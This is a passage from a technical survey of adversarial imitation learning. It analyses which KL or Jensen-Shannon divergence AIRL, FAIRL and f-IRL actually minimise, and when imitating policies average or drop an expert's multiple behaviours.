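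However, AIRL's penalty is too small for this argument. KL(ρπ‖ρπ̃) is the average KL between the two policies plus the KL between their state frequencies, and AIRL's objective includes only the first term. It therefore gives a lower bound on the reverse KL instead of the upper bound the argument needs. Arenz and Neumann's proof starts from the KL between whole trajectories, which is large enough, but then incorrectly multiplies it by 1 − γ.

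Suppose that, in the example, passing left and passing right instead lead onto two different roads, where the car then stays, and that γ = 0.9. Starting from the fair coin, the policy that maximises AIRL's objective goes left with probability 0.9998. The true reverse KL rises from 0.087 to 0.355, but the supposed upper bound on it falls from 0.087 to −0.267, which is impossible because a divergence is never negative. Dividing the penalty by 1 − γ, which makes it ten times larger here, fixes the proof. With that change, one full update again gives a probability of exactly 0.7 of going left.

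Without the repair, AIRL has the same guarantee as other adversarial methods, which is that small policy steps lower the reverse KL if the discriminator is ideal. If the policy converges, it converges to a point where the reverse KL has zero gradient. Large steps may still work in practice. Arenz and Neumann built an offline algorithm on the same objective and tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The algorithm took 10,000 policy gradient steps per round and appeared to do better than ValueDICE, an adversarial method that took one. But it started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, and it failed to learn when started from a random policy.

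### Which KL belongs to which part of AIRL?

| Part of AIRL | Distributions compared | Divergence | When this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network R | Expert's trajectories and the reward model's | Forward KL | As the intended objective; AIRL's gradient matches it only at the shared solution |
| Policy step with R fixed | Learner's trajectories and the reward model's | Reverse KL | Without discounting |
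| Policy over the whole of training | ρπ and ρE | Reverse KL | With an ideal discriminator and small policy steps |

The last row is the relevant one for comparing AIRL with GAIL and FAIRL, since it also concerns the learner's occupancy measure. So under the usual idealised assumptions, AIRL minimises the reverse KL in the sense that matters for choosing a divergence.

The reverse KL description is also the most common, partly because it requires only the discriminator's output. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes out the special discriminator and cites Ghasemipour and colleagues for the reverse KL. *OPIRL* (2021) gives the maximum-likelihood and reverse KL accounts within a few lines of each other. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses AIRL as the standard example of a reverse KL method. Work on recovering rewards tends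 to keep the older account. For example, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces AIRL as a solution to a maximum-likelihood problem.

### Is a transferable reward still recovered?

Some implementations keep AIRL's reward formula but train an ordinary discriminator. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), for example, does this in its version of GAIL, though its AIRL keeps the special discriminator. In theory this does not hurt the policy, since the ideal logit is ℓ either way. But Finn and colleagues expected their discriminator to make training more stable, because its ideal form no longer depends on the policy. In AIRL's version for single state-action pairs, the state term brings some of that dependence back.

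This variant doesn't recover a reward, though, because an ordinary discriminator's logit goes to zero as the learner approaches the expert. Ni and colleagues give it a separate name, f-MAX-RKL, for this reason. Adding log π back to the final logit wouldn't help, since the result would just be log π, which is the policy in another form.

The special discriminator doesn't solve this problem by itself either. If R is unrestricted, it ends up as log E(a|s), which rewards the actions that suited the original environment. To obtain something transferable, Fu and colleagues split R into two networks:

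R(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h are a shaping reward, a bonus for moving towards promising states. Adding such a bonus to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations from one environment can't reveal how much shaping a reward contains. If the environment changes, a bonus tied to the old one can favour the wrong behaviour. The split gives the shaping somewhere else to go, so that g can represent the task alone.

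Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant. The proof requires a true reward that depends only on the state, a deterministic environment, sufficiently connected states, and a learner that has matched the expert. Until the learner matches the expert, g also absorbs the term log(ρE(s)/ρπ(s)), because that term depends only on the state. The formula has another problem in a random environment, because h(s′) depends on where an action happened to lead, while the ideal logit doesn't.

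Their experiments support the need for the split. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward. After the researchers changed the transitions, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while one trained on the unrestricted reward was barely better than random. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

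The hardest test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After AIRL had learned the reward, the researchers shrank and disabled two of the robot's legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change. The learned reward was good enough for the robot to crawl forwards, but it scored less than half as much as with the true reward. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt ordinary imitation. On HalfCheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

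Ni and colleagues tested rewards more directly, by training a new policy from scratch on each one. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained on AIRL's reward reached −3% of the expert's score, while the one trained on the reward from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reached 96%. However, their version of AIRL, which replaced the original policy optimiser, had already failed to imitate the expert despite heavy tuning. The result shows that AIRL can be fragile, but it is weak evidence about the reward AIRL recovers when training succeeds. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the choice of policy optimiser affects whether a transferable reward can be extracted, and proposes using one optimiser to recover the reward and another to train on it.

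*f-IRL* offers an alternative that recovers a reward for any f-divergence without a special discriminator. It trains a policy on a state-only reward network, estimates the density ratio between the expert's and the learner's state frequencies, and then updates the reward network using the gradient of the chosen divergence. That gradient contains f(u) − u f′(u), which is the policy reward from the general rule with its sign reversed. The algorithm uses this quantity to update the reward network and never gives it directly to the policy, so the reward doesn't fade to zero when the learner succeeds.

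New HalfCheetah policies trained on the rewards from *f-IRL* reached 102% of the expert's score, averaged over forward KL, reverse KL and JS. On the disabled Ant, *f-IRL* scored 141 and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored 146. Ni and colleagues list AIRL there at 130, the same figure Fu and colleagues published, so its small gap from the other two may reflect different code. *f-IRL* does need more reinforcement learning in each round, because its gradient assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward.

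## Does FAIRL minimise the forward KL divergence?

FAIRL uses AIRL's training loop with a different reward formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the change as a one-line modification and present FAIRL as the forward KL counterpart of AIRL. But under the assumptions that make AIRL a reverse KL method (an ideal discriminator and small policy steps), FAIRL's steps move the policy away from the expert, so it does not minimise the forward KL. A calculation short enough to check by hand shows this, but it does not explain why FAIRL produced good policies in the original experiments.

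### Where the reward comes from

Under f-MAX, the reward for forward KL is u, whose average under the learner is 1 for every policy that covers the expert's behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that there is "no signal to train the policy". They looked for a reward whose average does depend on the policy, and chose

r = −ℓ exp(ℓ) = −u log u.

The average of FAIRL's reward under the learner is Σ ρE log(ρπ/ρE), which equals −KL(ρE‖ρπ), the negative of the forward KL. In the running example, the reward is −0.471 for left and +0.306 for right, and the average is −0.082.

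### A constant average can still train a policy

Within one update, the rewards stay at 1.4 for left and 0.6 for right. If the learner raises its probability of left from 0.5 to 0.51, its average reward rises from 1 to 1.008 and the forward KL falls from 0.082 to 0.074. The discriminator then adjusts, which changes the rewards to 1.37 and 0.61 and returns the average to 1. Left still has the higher reward, so the next update also moves the policy towards the expert. The average reward is 1 at the start of every update, so it doesn't track progress, but the policy still improves because it learns from the difference between the two rewards.

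*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) proves that a frozen ideal discriminator gives the correct gradient for f-divergences in general, including forward KL. This is called the gradient matching property. Ghasemipour and colleagues' convergence claim for f-MAX also covers any f, so they had no need to make an exception for forward KL.

Separate work reaches the same reward without a discriminator. In *f-Policy Gradients*, Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) train agents to reach goals by matching the distribution of visited states to a goal distribution. They differentiate the divergence directly and find that the gradient has the same form as a policy gradient with a certain reward, although it isn't the gradient of that reward's average. They write the learner's distribution first in the divergence, so they call the forward KL "RKL", and its signal is u. In a gridworld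 where the goal lay behind a wall, a policy trained on this supposedly missing signal found the way around.

Agarwal and colleagues also criticise f-MAX and similar methods for treating a policy-dependent reward as if it were fixed. The objection is fair for large updates, but for a small one the fixed reward gives the same gradient as their formula. Their own algorithm also takes several limited policy steps before it estimates the densities again.

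### What a step on FAIRL's reward does

FAIRL rewards right more than left in the running example, although the expert goes left more often than the learner. Lowering the learner's probability of left from 0.5 to 0.49 raises the forward KL from 0.082 to 0.090.

The average of FAIRL's reward is −KL, but using reinforcement learning to increase it raises the KL, because reinforcement learning freezes u. Consider a step in the right direction, from 0.5 to 0.51. To first order, the new proportions of left and right lower the average by 0.0078 and the change in u raises it by 0.0158, so the average rises by 0.008 and the KL falls by the same amount. With u frozen, only the loss of 0.0078 remains, so reinforcement learning steps the other way.

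The slope of the reward −u log u shows where this happens, because it is −(1 + ℓ) times the slope of the correct reward, u.

| Log-ratio ℓ | Correct reward u | FAIRL's reward | FAIRL's slope relative to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.034 | 4 |
| −3 | 0.050 | 0.149 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.72 | −2.72 | −2 |
| 3 | 20.1 | −60.3 | −4 |

FAIRL's reward rises until ℓ = −1, where the expert visits a pair about 37% as often as the learner, and then falls, so it fails the convexity test. Near a perfect match, where every ℓ is close to zero, the slope is the negative of the correct one. A small step there raises the forward KL in any environment. It also raises JS and the reverse KL, since all three divergences differ only by constant factors when the two distributions are close.

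Running the reward rule backwards identifies what FAIRL's steps do everywhere else. The generator is −½u(log u)², so an ideal small step increases

½ Σ ρE ℓ²,

which is half of the expert's average squared log-ratio. This quantity is zero when the learner matches the expert and positive otherwise. Idealised FAIRL therefore maximises something for which perfect imitation is the worst possible result.

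With only two actions, the learner moves away from the expert wherever it starts. One action always has u above 1 and gets a negative reward, while the other has u below 1 and gets a positive one. A learner that starts at 0.5 ends up always going right, and one that starts at 0.8 ends up always going left. Each drops one of the expert's behaviours, which a forward KL method should prevent, so its forward KL is infinite.

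More actions don't help if the policy can set their probabilities freely. Suppose that each update maximises the frozen reward while limiting the KL from the old policy, roughly as TRPO does. For a small step in a single decision, the forward KL then changes in proportion to

Σ ρE (u − 1) log u.

The factors u − 1 and log u always have the same sign, so the sum is positive unless the learner already matches the expert. Restricted policies and long tasks can behave differently, because the learner can't adjust each probability separately. In those cases, a step is guaranteed to be wrong only when the learner is close to matching the expert.

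### How published accounts treat the claim

Later papers have mostly kept the forward KL label. Ni and colleagues state in an appendix that FAIRL optimises forward KL over state-action pairs, but their main theorem implies that it doesn't. The theorem gives the gradient of the divergence using the quantity f(u) − u f′(u), which is −u for forward KL, and they point out that this quantity always decreases as u rises. A reward consistent with the theorem must therefore always increase with u, but FAIRL's reward doesn't. They did not include FAIRL in their experiments.

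*Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on image generators, distinguishes the true gradient of an f-divergence from the update obtained by holding an optimal discriminator fixed, and notes that the two coincide only for particular choices of the generator function f. This supports the general point but does not test FAIRL.

Inferring the divergence from the average reward isn't always harmful. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains language models with a check for correct answers and a discriminator that compares their output with human demonstrations. It uses D itself as the discriminator's reward and infers from the average of D that training minimises the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, another f-divergence. Leaving the correctness check aside, the reward rule implies that a reward of D, with the discriminator frozen, instead lowers KL(ρE‖M), where M is the equal mixture of expert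 and learner. But D always rises with u, so the policy still moves towards the demonstrations. FAIRL's problem is more serious because the slope of its formula changes sign.

### The "outwards to inwards" reading

Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the unusual shape of their reward as encouraging the policy to visit pairs where the expert has slightly less weight than the learner. The reward neither encourages nor discourages visits to pairs where the learner has far more weight, and it severely penalises visits to pairs where the expert has more. They conclude that the learner starts by covering regions where the expert's distribution has low probability and gradually moves towards its modes.

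The description of the shape is accurate, and the first half of the explanation is plausible. A learner that spends most of its time where the expert almost never goes will find higher rewards nearer the expert. The second half is harder to defend. When the learner reaches the edge of the expert's distribution, it still puts too little weight on the modes, so the modes have positive ℓ and the most negative rewards. The frozen reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to move further in.

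### How could FAIRL still succeed?

One hypothesis is that practical training keeps most of the learner's state-action pairs below ℓ = −1, where FAIRL's reward does rise with the ratio. With exact averages, being far from the expert would not be enough to make the reward push the learner towards it. Suppose that the expert's action is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner's has the same distribution but with mean μ. Half of the expert's average squared log-ratio is then ½(μ² + μ⁴/4), so the gradient of the average frozen reward with respect to μ is μ + μ³/2, which pushes the learner away from the expert at any distance.

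At μ = 6, however, more than 99.7% of the learner's actions have ℓ below −1, and their rewards favour moving towards the expert. Rare actions with enormous negative rewards outweigh them. About 70% of batches of 256 actions contain no negative rewards, and such a batch will normally move the learner towards the expert. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 also makes the average push at μ = 6 point towards the expert, though it fades to zero about four standard deviations away.

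This could explain why Orsini and colleagues found that clipping large rewards helped FAIRL significantly but helped other reward functions little or not at all. They suspect that FAIRL performs poorly because its exponential term can become very large. The size of the reward also matters in the bell-curve example. But in the driving example, FAIRL still moves the wrong way even though no reward is larger than 0.5, so clipping can't be a complete remedy.

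The small number of demonstrations may have a larger effect. A discriminator that memorises a few trajectories gives a low D to nearly all of the learner's state-action pairs, even when the learner behaves much like the expert. Their logits would then stay well below zero, and FAIRL's reward would rank the pairs correctly. Ghasemipour and colleagues used between 4 and 32 demonstrations and kept only every twentieth state-action pair.

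Their settings fit this explanation. They penalised steep changes in the discriminator's output, which tends to keep logits close to zero, and found that FAIRL and AIRL needed very different penalty weights. They searched weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for AIRL. A weaker penalty lets the discriminator separate the two sets of pairs more sharply. They also multiplied FAIRL's reward by 64 to 256, compared with 2 to 16 for AIRL. Large multipliers make sense if typical rewards are small, and FAIRL's reward never exceeds 0.368 when ℓ is below −1. They clipped logits to between −10 and 10, but this removes only the most extreme punishments, since a logit of 10 still gives a reward of about −220,000.

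The policy optimiser is a less likely explanation. Ghasemipour and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for random behaviour and so resists drift towards a single action. For a single decision, when the learner is close to matching the expert, this bonus would have to outweigh FAIRL's reward to make the learner stable. With the reward multiplied by 64 or more, the bonus has at most 1/64 of the reward's weight.

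Chirra and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They recorded log-ratios while training with GAIL's reward and with the reward from their automated search, and found that many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. FAIRL's reward falls as the log-ratio rises from −1 to 0. Their FAIRL agents performed poorly, which they attribute to the exponential drop at positive log-ratios, but a reward that falls over the most common log-ratios would also explain it. FAIRL may produce different log-ratios from the two methods they plotted, so a proper test would record FAIRL's own log-ratios during successful and failed runs. If the hypothesis is right, successful runs should have few learner pairs with log-ratios above −1.

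The hypothesis would also explain FAIRL's sensitivity to its settings. Ghasemipour and colleagues had more trouble finding good settings for FAIRL than for AIRL, and in a grid search on Ant, AIRL performed well over a wider range, though they ran each setting only once. If FAIRL depends on an imperfect discriminator, its success is weak evidence for the merits of forward KL, and improving the discriminator could even make the policy worse.

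### Training on the density ratio itself

The simplest fix is to use the reward that Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected, u = exp(ℓ). This reward uses the same discriminator and gives the correct gradient, but it is noisy. Its variance under the learner is the average of u² minus 1, which is the chi-squared divergence. In the bell-curve example this is exp(μ²) − 1, or about 1.7 when the learner is one standard deviation from the expert, 54 at two and 8,100 at three. Almost all the signal then comes from rare visits to places that the expert prefers. FAIRL has the same problem because its reward contains the same exponential.

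Clipping works better here than it does for FAIRL. A reward of u capped at some value c never decreases as u grows, so it still belongs to an f-divergence. The generator is u log u up to c and continues as a straight line beyond it. Clipping reduces noise, but the modified divergence stays finite when the learner omits one of the expert's behaviours, which weakens forward KL's pressure to cover them all.

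Even with an exact u, the learner can't learn about a behaviour it never tries. A policy that always goes right gets a reward of 0.3 every time and has no other reward to compare it with, even though its forward KL is infinite. Such methods need enough exploration to sample every behaviour of the expert.

Similar methods exist for GANs. *Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of f-divergence GAN* (2022) estimates the log-ratio with an ordinary classifier and inserts it into the formula for the divergence's gradient. FAIRL inserts the same estimate into the formula for the divergence's value, then uses reinforcement learning to obtain a gradient.

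### Learning a reward from the exact gradient

Ni and colleagues' f-IRL algorithm takes a longer route, through a separate reward network. Its policy maximises the network's reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α. Under such a policy, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the environment's own probability for it times exp(total reward/α). Raising the reward of one state therefore makes the learner visit other states more often if they tend to occur in the same trajectories. This lets Ni and colleagues write the gradient of the divergence as a covariance. For forward KL it is

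−(1/αT) × cov(Σₜ u(sₜ), Σₜ ∇R(sₜ)),

where T is the number of steps, R is the reward network, ∇R is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Following this gradient downhill raises the reward along trajectories with a high total density ratio. The ratio here compares state frequencies only, so the method minimises forward KL over states and leaves the actions unspecified.

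If left and right in the driving example are two states with separate rewards, and T and α are 1, then the covariance between u and an indicator for left at the fair coin is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The algorithm raises the reward for left at that rate, which is also the maximum-likelihood rate. The constant average of u is not a problem, because covariance depends only on differences from the average.

The exact formula was hard to use in large problems. When the learner was far from the expert, its own trajectories provided little information and learning was slow, so Ni and colleagues calculated the covariance over an equal mixture of learner and expert trajectories whenever they had demonstrations. This biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert, so their results on locomotion tasks are not a pure test of forward KL. The formula also assumes an optimal policy, but the algorithm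 trains the policy for only ten episodes between reward updates, starting each time from the previous policy.

In a smaller experiment on Reacher, the simulated arm, Ni and colleagues specified where the fingertip should spend its time, using a target density with one or two bell-shaped peaks. They based each estimate of the learner's density on 1,000 trajectories. The forward KL version of f-IRL reached a lower forward KL than GAIL, AIRL, the reverse KL version of f-MAX and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This is more direct evidence than a task score because the experiment measured the divergence that the method is supposed to reduce.

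## When does a policy average the expert's behaviours, and when does it pick one?

Researchers usually care about the direction of the KL because an expert can have several distinct behaviours, or modes, like the driver who passes the obstacle on either side. They commonly call forward KL mode-covering, because it pushes a policy to give some probability to every mode, and reverse KL mode-seeking, because it lets a policy concentrate on some of them. Both labels apply when the policy can't match the expert exactly. Even then, a policy can lose behaviours for reasons that have little to do with the divergence.

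### A three-action example

Suppose an expert picks action a or action b with probability ½ each and never takes a third action, c, which is harmful. The learner can choose between only two policies. One always picks a. The other, the mixed policy, takes c with probability q and otherwise picks a or b with equal probability.

| Divergence | Always a | Mixed policy | Mixed policy at q = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
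| Forward KL | Infinite | −ln(1 − q) | 0.580 |
| Reverse KL | ln 2 = 0.693 | Infinite for any q above 0 | Infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.216 | Rises from 0 to 0.693 as q goes from 0 to 1 | 0.184 |

Forward KL is infinite for the first policy because that policy never takes b. For the mixed policy, the ratio u is 1/(1 − q) at both a and b. The harmful action c is left out of the average because the expert never takes it, so it affects the divergence only by reducing the probability of a and b. Forward KL is therefore lower for the mixed policy even if that policy takes c 99% of the time, which gives a divergence of 4.6.

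Under reverse KL, the policy that always picks a has a divergence of log(1/½) = log 2, because it picks a twice as often as the expert does. Never picking b adds nothing to this. The mixed policy has an infinite divergence if it gives c any probability at all, because the expert never picks c.

Under JS, the two policies tie at exactly q = ½. At that point, the mixed policy spends half of its time on things the expert does and half on something the expert never does. For the policy that always picks a, the roles are reversed, since the expert spends half of its time on a and half on something that policy never does. JS is symmetric, so the two divergences are equal. JS is lower for the mixed policy when q is below ½, and lower for the policy that always picks a when q is above ½.

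The infinities depend on probabilities of exactly zero. If the first policy took b once in 100 tries, its forward KL would be 1.61, the same as for a mixed policy with q = 0.80. And if the expert took c by mistake about 4% of the time, reverse KL would be the same for "always a" as for a mixed policy that takes c 44% of the time. Human demonstrators do make such mistakes, so reverse KL gives less protection against harmful actions than an infinite penalty would. Alpha-divergences between the two KL directions make both penalties finite.

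### Averaging two steering angles

In the three-action example, the mixed policy takes the harmful action by definition. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the harm comes from the shape of the policy, which is often a single bell curve. Suppose the expert's steering is an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1, and steering at 0 hits the obstacle. The learner's policy is one bell curve, also with standard deviation 1, and only its centre can change.

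| Divergence | Centred at 0 | Centred at +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 3.81 | 8.31 |
| Reverse KL | 2.69 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.46 | 0.22 |

For a bell curve of fixed width, −log π is half the squared distance from the centre, plus a constant. Minimising forward KL is then ordinary least-squares regression, and the best prediction is the average action. Fewer than 5% of the learner's actions fall within one standard deviation of either peak, so "mode-covering" is a poor description of the result. If the width is also learned, minimising forward KL gives a standard deviation of about 3.2. That curve covers both peaks, but 47% of its actions fall between −2 and 2, compared with 16% of the expert's.

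When one bell curve is fitted to two peaks, reverse KL has two minima, one near each peak. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, likewise notes that the model captures one peak and could equally have captured the other. Where training starts determines which minimum the learner finds.

JS is also lower for a single peak here, although at q = 0.44 it was lower for the mixed policy. The result changes because the mixed policy takes the expert's actions 56% of the time, whereas the centred bell curve rarely does what the expert does. This explains why researchers label JS inconsistently. Ke and colleagues group it with forward KL as mode-covering, but add that it can also be mode-seeking. Ghasemipour and colleagues group it with reverse KL as more mode-seeking.

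### Tests on a bandit and a small grid

Ke and colleagues tested the mode argument on two very small problems. One is a bandit, a task with a single decision, and it matches the three-action example with q = 0.44. They calculated each divergence exactly for three policies: always a, always b, and mixed. Reverse KL was lowest for a policy that always takes the same action, while forward KL and JS were lowest for the mixed policy, as in the table above. The JS result depends on the noise setting, because JS would have been lowest for a single-action policy if the mixed policy had taken the third action slightly more than half of the time. They also varied the noise and found that JS lies between the two KL directions.

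The other problem is a three-by-three grid with a start, a goal and an undesirable square in the centre. The expert takes different routes around the centre, and random noise disturbs the learner's choices and movements. Ke and colleagues again computed the exact divergence for every policy in the class. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the best policy under forward KL and JS interpolated between the routes, which the researchers consider unsafe.

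A real learner has to estimate the divergence from samples, so Ke and colleagues compared such estimates with the exact values. Among the policies that looked best, the estimates for forward KL and JS were often far too low. They suggest this is because an average over the learner's samples leaves out any action the learner never takes. For the policy that always picks a, for example, averaging u log u over its own actions gives −0.347, although the true forward KL is infinite. The corresponding estimate for JS is 0.042 instead of 0.216, while the estimate for reverse KL is the correct 0.693. But reverse KL can also be hard to estimate, because the function that the discriminator must learn is unbounded where the learner does things the expert almost never does. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that learning this function may take exponentially many samples.

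Finally, Ke and colleagues trained policies by policy gradient. In both tasks, the reverse KL version settled on one behaviour, while the forward KL and JS versions interpolated. This is weak evidence for their prediction that forward KL and JS would be more prone to local minima, because interpolating policies were already best for those divergences in the exact calculation. In the bandit, a single angle controlled all three probabilities, so the learner couldn't match the expert exactly under any divergence.

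These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they are too small to show how often the problem arises in robotics. In Ke and colleagues' larger tests on simulated robots, the expert was a reinforcement-learning policy with only one behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues hypothesised that mode-seeking helps when demonstrations are scarce, because a good imitator should produce trajectories that are likely under the expert. Their benchmark results neither supported nor refuted this, and they concluded that a proper test needs experts with several behaviours, which their benchmarks also lacked.

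### Is one behaviour enough?

Ke and colleagues argue that picking one behaviour is "predictable and safe", because the learner then does only what someone has already seen the demonstrator do. They also expect learning a separate policy for every behaviour to be very slow. Their argument is convincing for the car and the obstacle, because a passenger gains nothing from variety.

The case for picking one behaviour is less convincing when circumstances can rule that behaviour out. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with several different joint positions. Averaging those positions may produce one that doesn't reach the point, but a policy that has kept only one of them has no alternative when an obstacle or a joint limit rules it out. *VFP* (2025), which presents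 a robot policy for tasks with several valid actions, disagrees with Ke and colleagues and argues that a faithful imitator should cover every behaviour the expert shows in a given state. Its training objective includes a penalty on the distance between sets of the policy's actions and sets of the expert's. A related concern in language models is that training can reduce the variety of their answers.

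Rare behaviours are the most likely to be dropped. If the expert does something 1% of the time, a policy that never does it but otherwise matches the expert has a reverse KL of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.010, while its forward KL is infinite. Dropping the behaviour would matter a great deal if the 1% were emergency stops. However, keeping the stops helps only if the learner can recognise an emergency, since stopping at random 1% of the time is useless. If the learner's observations show the emergency, stopping is the right action in a different state, and a flexible enough policy can learn it without imitating the expert less well in other states.

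*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, gives a formal guarantee for forward KL. By Pinsker's inequality, if the forward KL is at most δ, the policy's probability for any single outcome differs from the target by at most √(δ/2). At δ = 0.02, for example, no probability is off by more than 0.1. The same bound holds for reverse KL, although the paper describes it as something reverse KL cannot offer. The two divergences differ on outcomes too rare for the bound to protect. A policy with a divergence of 0.02 may have dropped a 1% behaviour altogether if the divergence is reverse KL, but not if it is forward KL.

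### Three causes of a lost behaviour

The simplest reason a policy averages the expert's behaviours or drops one is that its distribution can only have one peak. A bell curve of fixed width can't represent both going left and going right, whatever the divergence. The choice between forward and reverse KL then only determines whether the policy averages the two or drops one.

A policy can also pick one behaviour because doing so minimises the divergence. In the three-action example, the learner could keep both of the expert's behaviours only by sometimes taking the harmful action. The policy that minimises forward KL does this, while the one that minimises reverse KL keeps a single behaviour. This cause disappears when the policy class contains the expert's policy, which then minimises all the divergences, so reverse KL does not inherently favour a single behaviour.

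The remaining cause is training that never reaches the optimum. A policy with a separate, freely adjustable probability for each action in each state has no bad local minima, because every f-divergence is convex in the occupancy measure, but it may still recover a neglected behaviour very slowly. Suppose a policy picks b with probability 0.01 and a otherwise, and training adjusts the log-odds of b. The slope of the forward KL is then −0.49, and that of the reverse KL is −0.045. At a probability of 0.001, the forward KL slope is still about −0.5, but the reverse KL slope shrinks to −0.007. Adversarial methods also need enough exploration to try b at all, while behavioural cloning doesn't, because its data already contain b.

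Research on GANs also suggests that training can cause mode collapse. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* concludes that GANs generate few modes because of a defect in the training procedure, not because of the divergence they minimise. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) constructs toy examples in which the generated distribution shrinks to a single point. In one, a kink in the discriminator causes the collapse. In another, the cause is numerical errors that build up because the training steps have a finite size, and stronger regularisation prevents the collapse.

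One often-cited failure of GAIL was probably a training failure rather than a result of minimising JS. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) had an agent move around a plane at constant speed, imitating demonstrations that followed three different circle-like paths. GAIL learned to move in circles but didn't separate the three paths, and Li and colleagues describe the result as an attempt to learn "an average policy". Ke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that GAIL interpolates between behaviours. But the GAIL policy in this test also received a random code with three possible values as input, so it could have assigned one path to each value. With that assignment, it could probably have matched the demonstrations closely, which would have given a lower JS than the average policy.

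Li and colleagues' own method, InfoGAIL, keeps the same policy network but changes the training. It draws a code at the start of each run and holds it fixed. Another network predicts the code from the agent's states and actions, and the policy's reward increases when the prediction is correct. This makes the policy's behaviour depend on the code, and in this test each value produced one of the three paths. A practical drawback is that the designer must choose in advance how many codes there are and how often each occurs. The paper also reports driving experiments, but those replaced JS with a Wasserstein distance, which isn't an f-divergence.

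### What richer policies change

If the policy can represent several behaviours, the mode argument is much weaker, and the usual predictions can even reverse. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studies how a model forgets old skills while it learns new ones, using a toy target with one peak for the old skill and one for the new. Forward KL training caused less forgetting than reverse KL training when the model had a single peak, but more when it had two. The two-peak test doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, though, because its forward KL data came only from the new skill and included nothing that would have trained the model to keep the old one.

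Datres and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes around obstacles, using 1,000 demonstrations of each task. A policy trained by regression predicted an average of the routes and failed every run in every task. On the two simpler tasks, all but one of the methods that can represent several behaviours succeeded in around 90% of runs or more. On the tasks with 16 routes, these methods found nearly all of the routes but succeeded in at most 52% of runs. Covering the expert's behaviours was necessary in these tasks but didn't guarantee success.

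Whether these richer policies avoid averaging depends heavily on how they are trained. Some use a latent code, as InfoGAIL does, but learn it by supervised training. One network compresses the demonstrated action into a code, and another reconstructs the action from the code and the observation. In use, the policy draws the code at random, so a penalty during training keeps the learned codes close to the distribution it draws from. If this penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about the action, and the policy goes back to averaging. To identify one of K equally likely behaviours, the code must carry at least ln K nats of information, which is 1.39 for four routes. On the four-route task, a penalty weight of 0.01 preserved 1.27 nats and gave 94% success, while a weight of 0.04 preserved none and gave 0%. Datres and colleagues point out that ACT, a popular robot-learning method,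 uses a default weight of 10, which they think is likely to produce policies with a single behaviour.

Diffusion and flow policies instead turn random noise into an action through a continuous transformation. If some noise values lead to "left" and others to "right", values in between may lead straight into the obstacle, unless the transformation changes very sharply at the boundary. Datres and colleagues prove that a smooth transformation can give substantial probability to only a limited number of well-separated behaviours. On the tasks with 16 routes, about half of the in-between noise values they tested led to invalid paths. So even a flexible policy can produce actions that the expert would never take.

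They also tested the policies on a real surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel on one side or the other of a sensitive area. The 90 demonstrations were split equally between the two sides, and each policy had 20 trials. The regression policy averaged the sides and never succeeded. One of the latent-code policies had collapsed to a single side during training but still succeeded in 85% of its trials, which supports Ke and colleagues' view that one behaviour can be enough. This policy had learned by reconstructing demonstrated actions, which shows that a policy can drop a behaviour without reverse KL.

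This choice rarely arises in standard robotics benchmarks. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The two performed about equally well on most tasks, and flow had a clear advantage only on a few that required high precision. Pan and colleagues then examined states where distinct behaviours should be easiest to find, such as when a robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from either side, and found that the flow policy's actions formed a single cluster. Replacing each action with the average of 64 samples should sharply reduce success if the policy mixes left and right, but success on that task fell only from 97% to 95%.

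Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are too sparse for averaging to be a problem. Robot observations have many dimensions, so a data set rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A policy can then learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one, without choosing at random. In a simulated kitchen where the experts completed the tasks in different orders, deterministic regression policies reproduced about as much of that variety as flow policies did. This may also be why Lazzati and colleagues saw so little variety from diffusion policies. When Pan and colleagues constructed data with two behaviours in the same state, regression averaged them, as expected.

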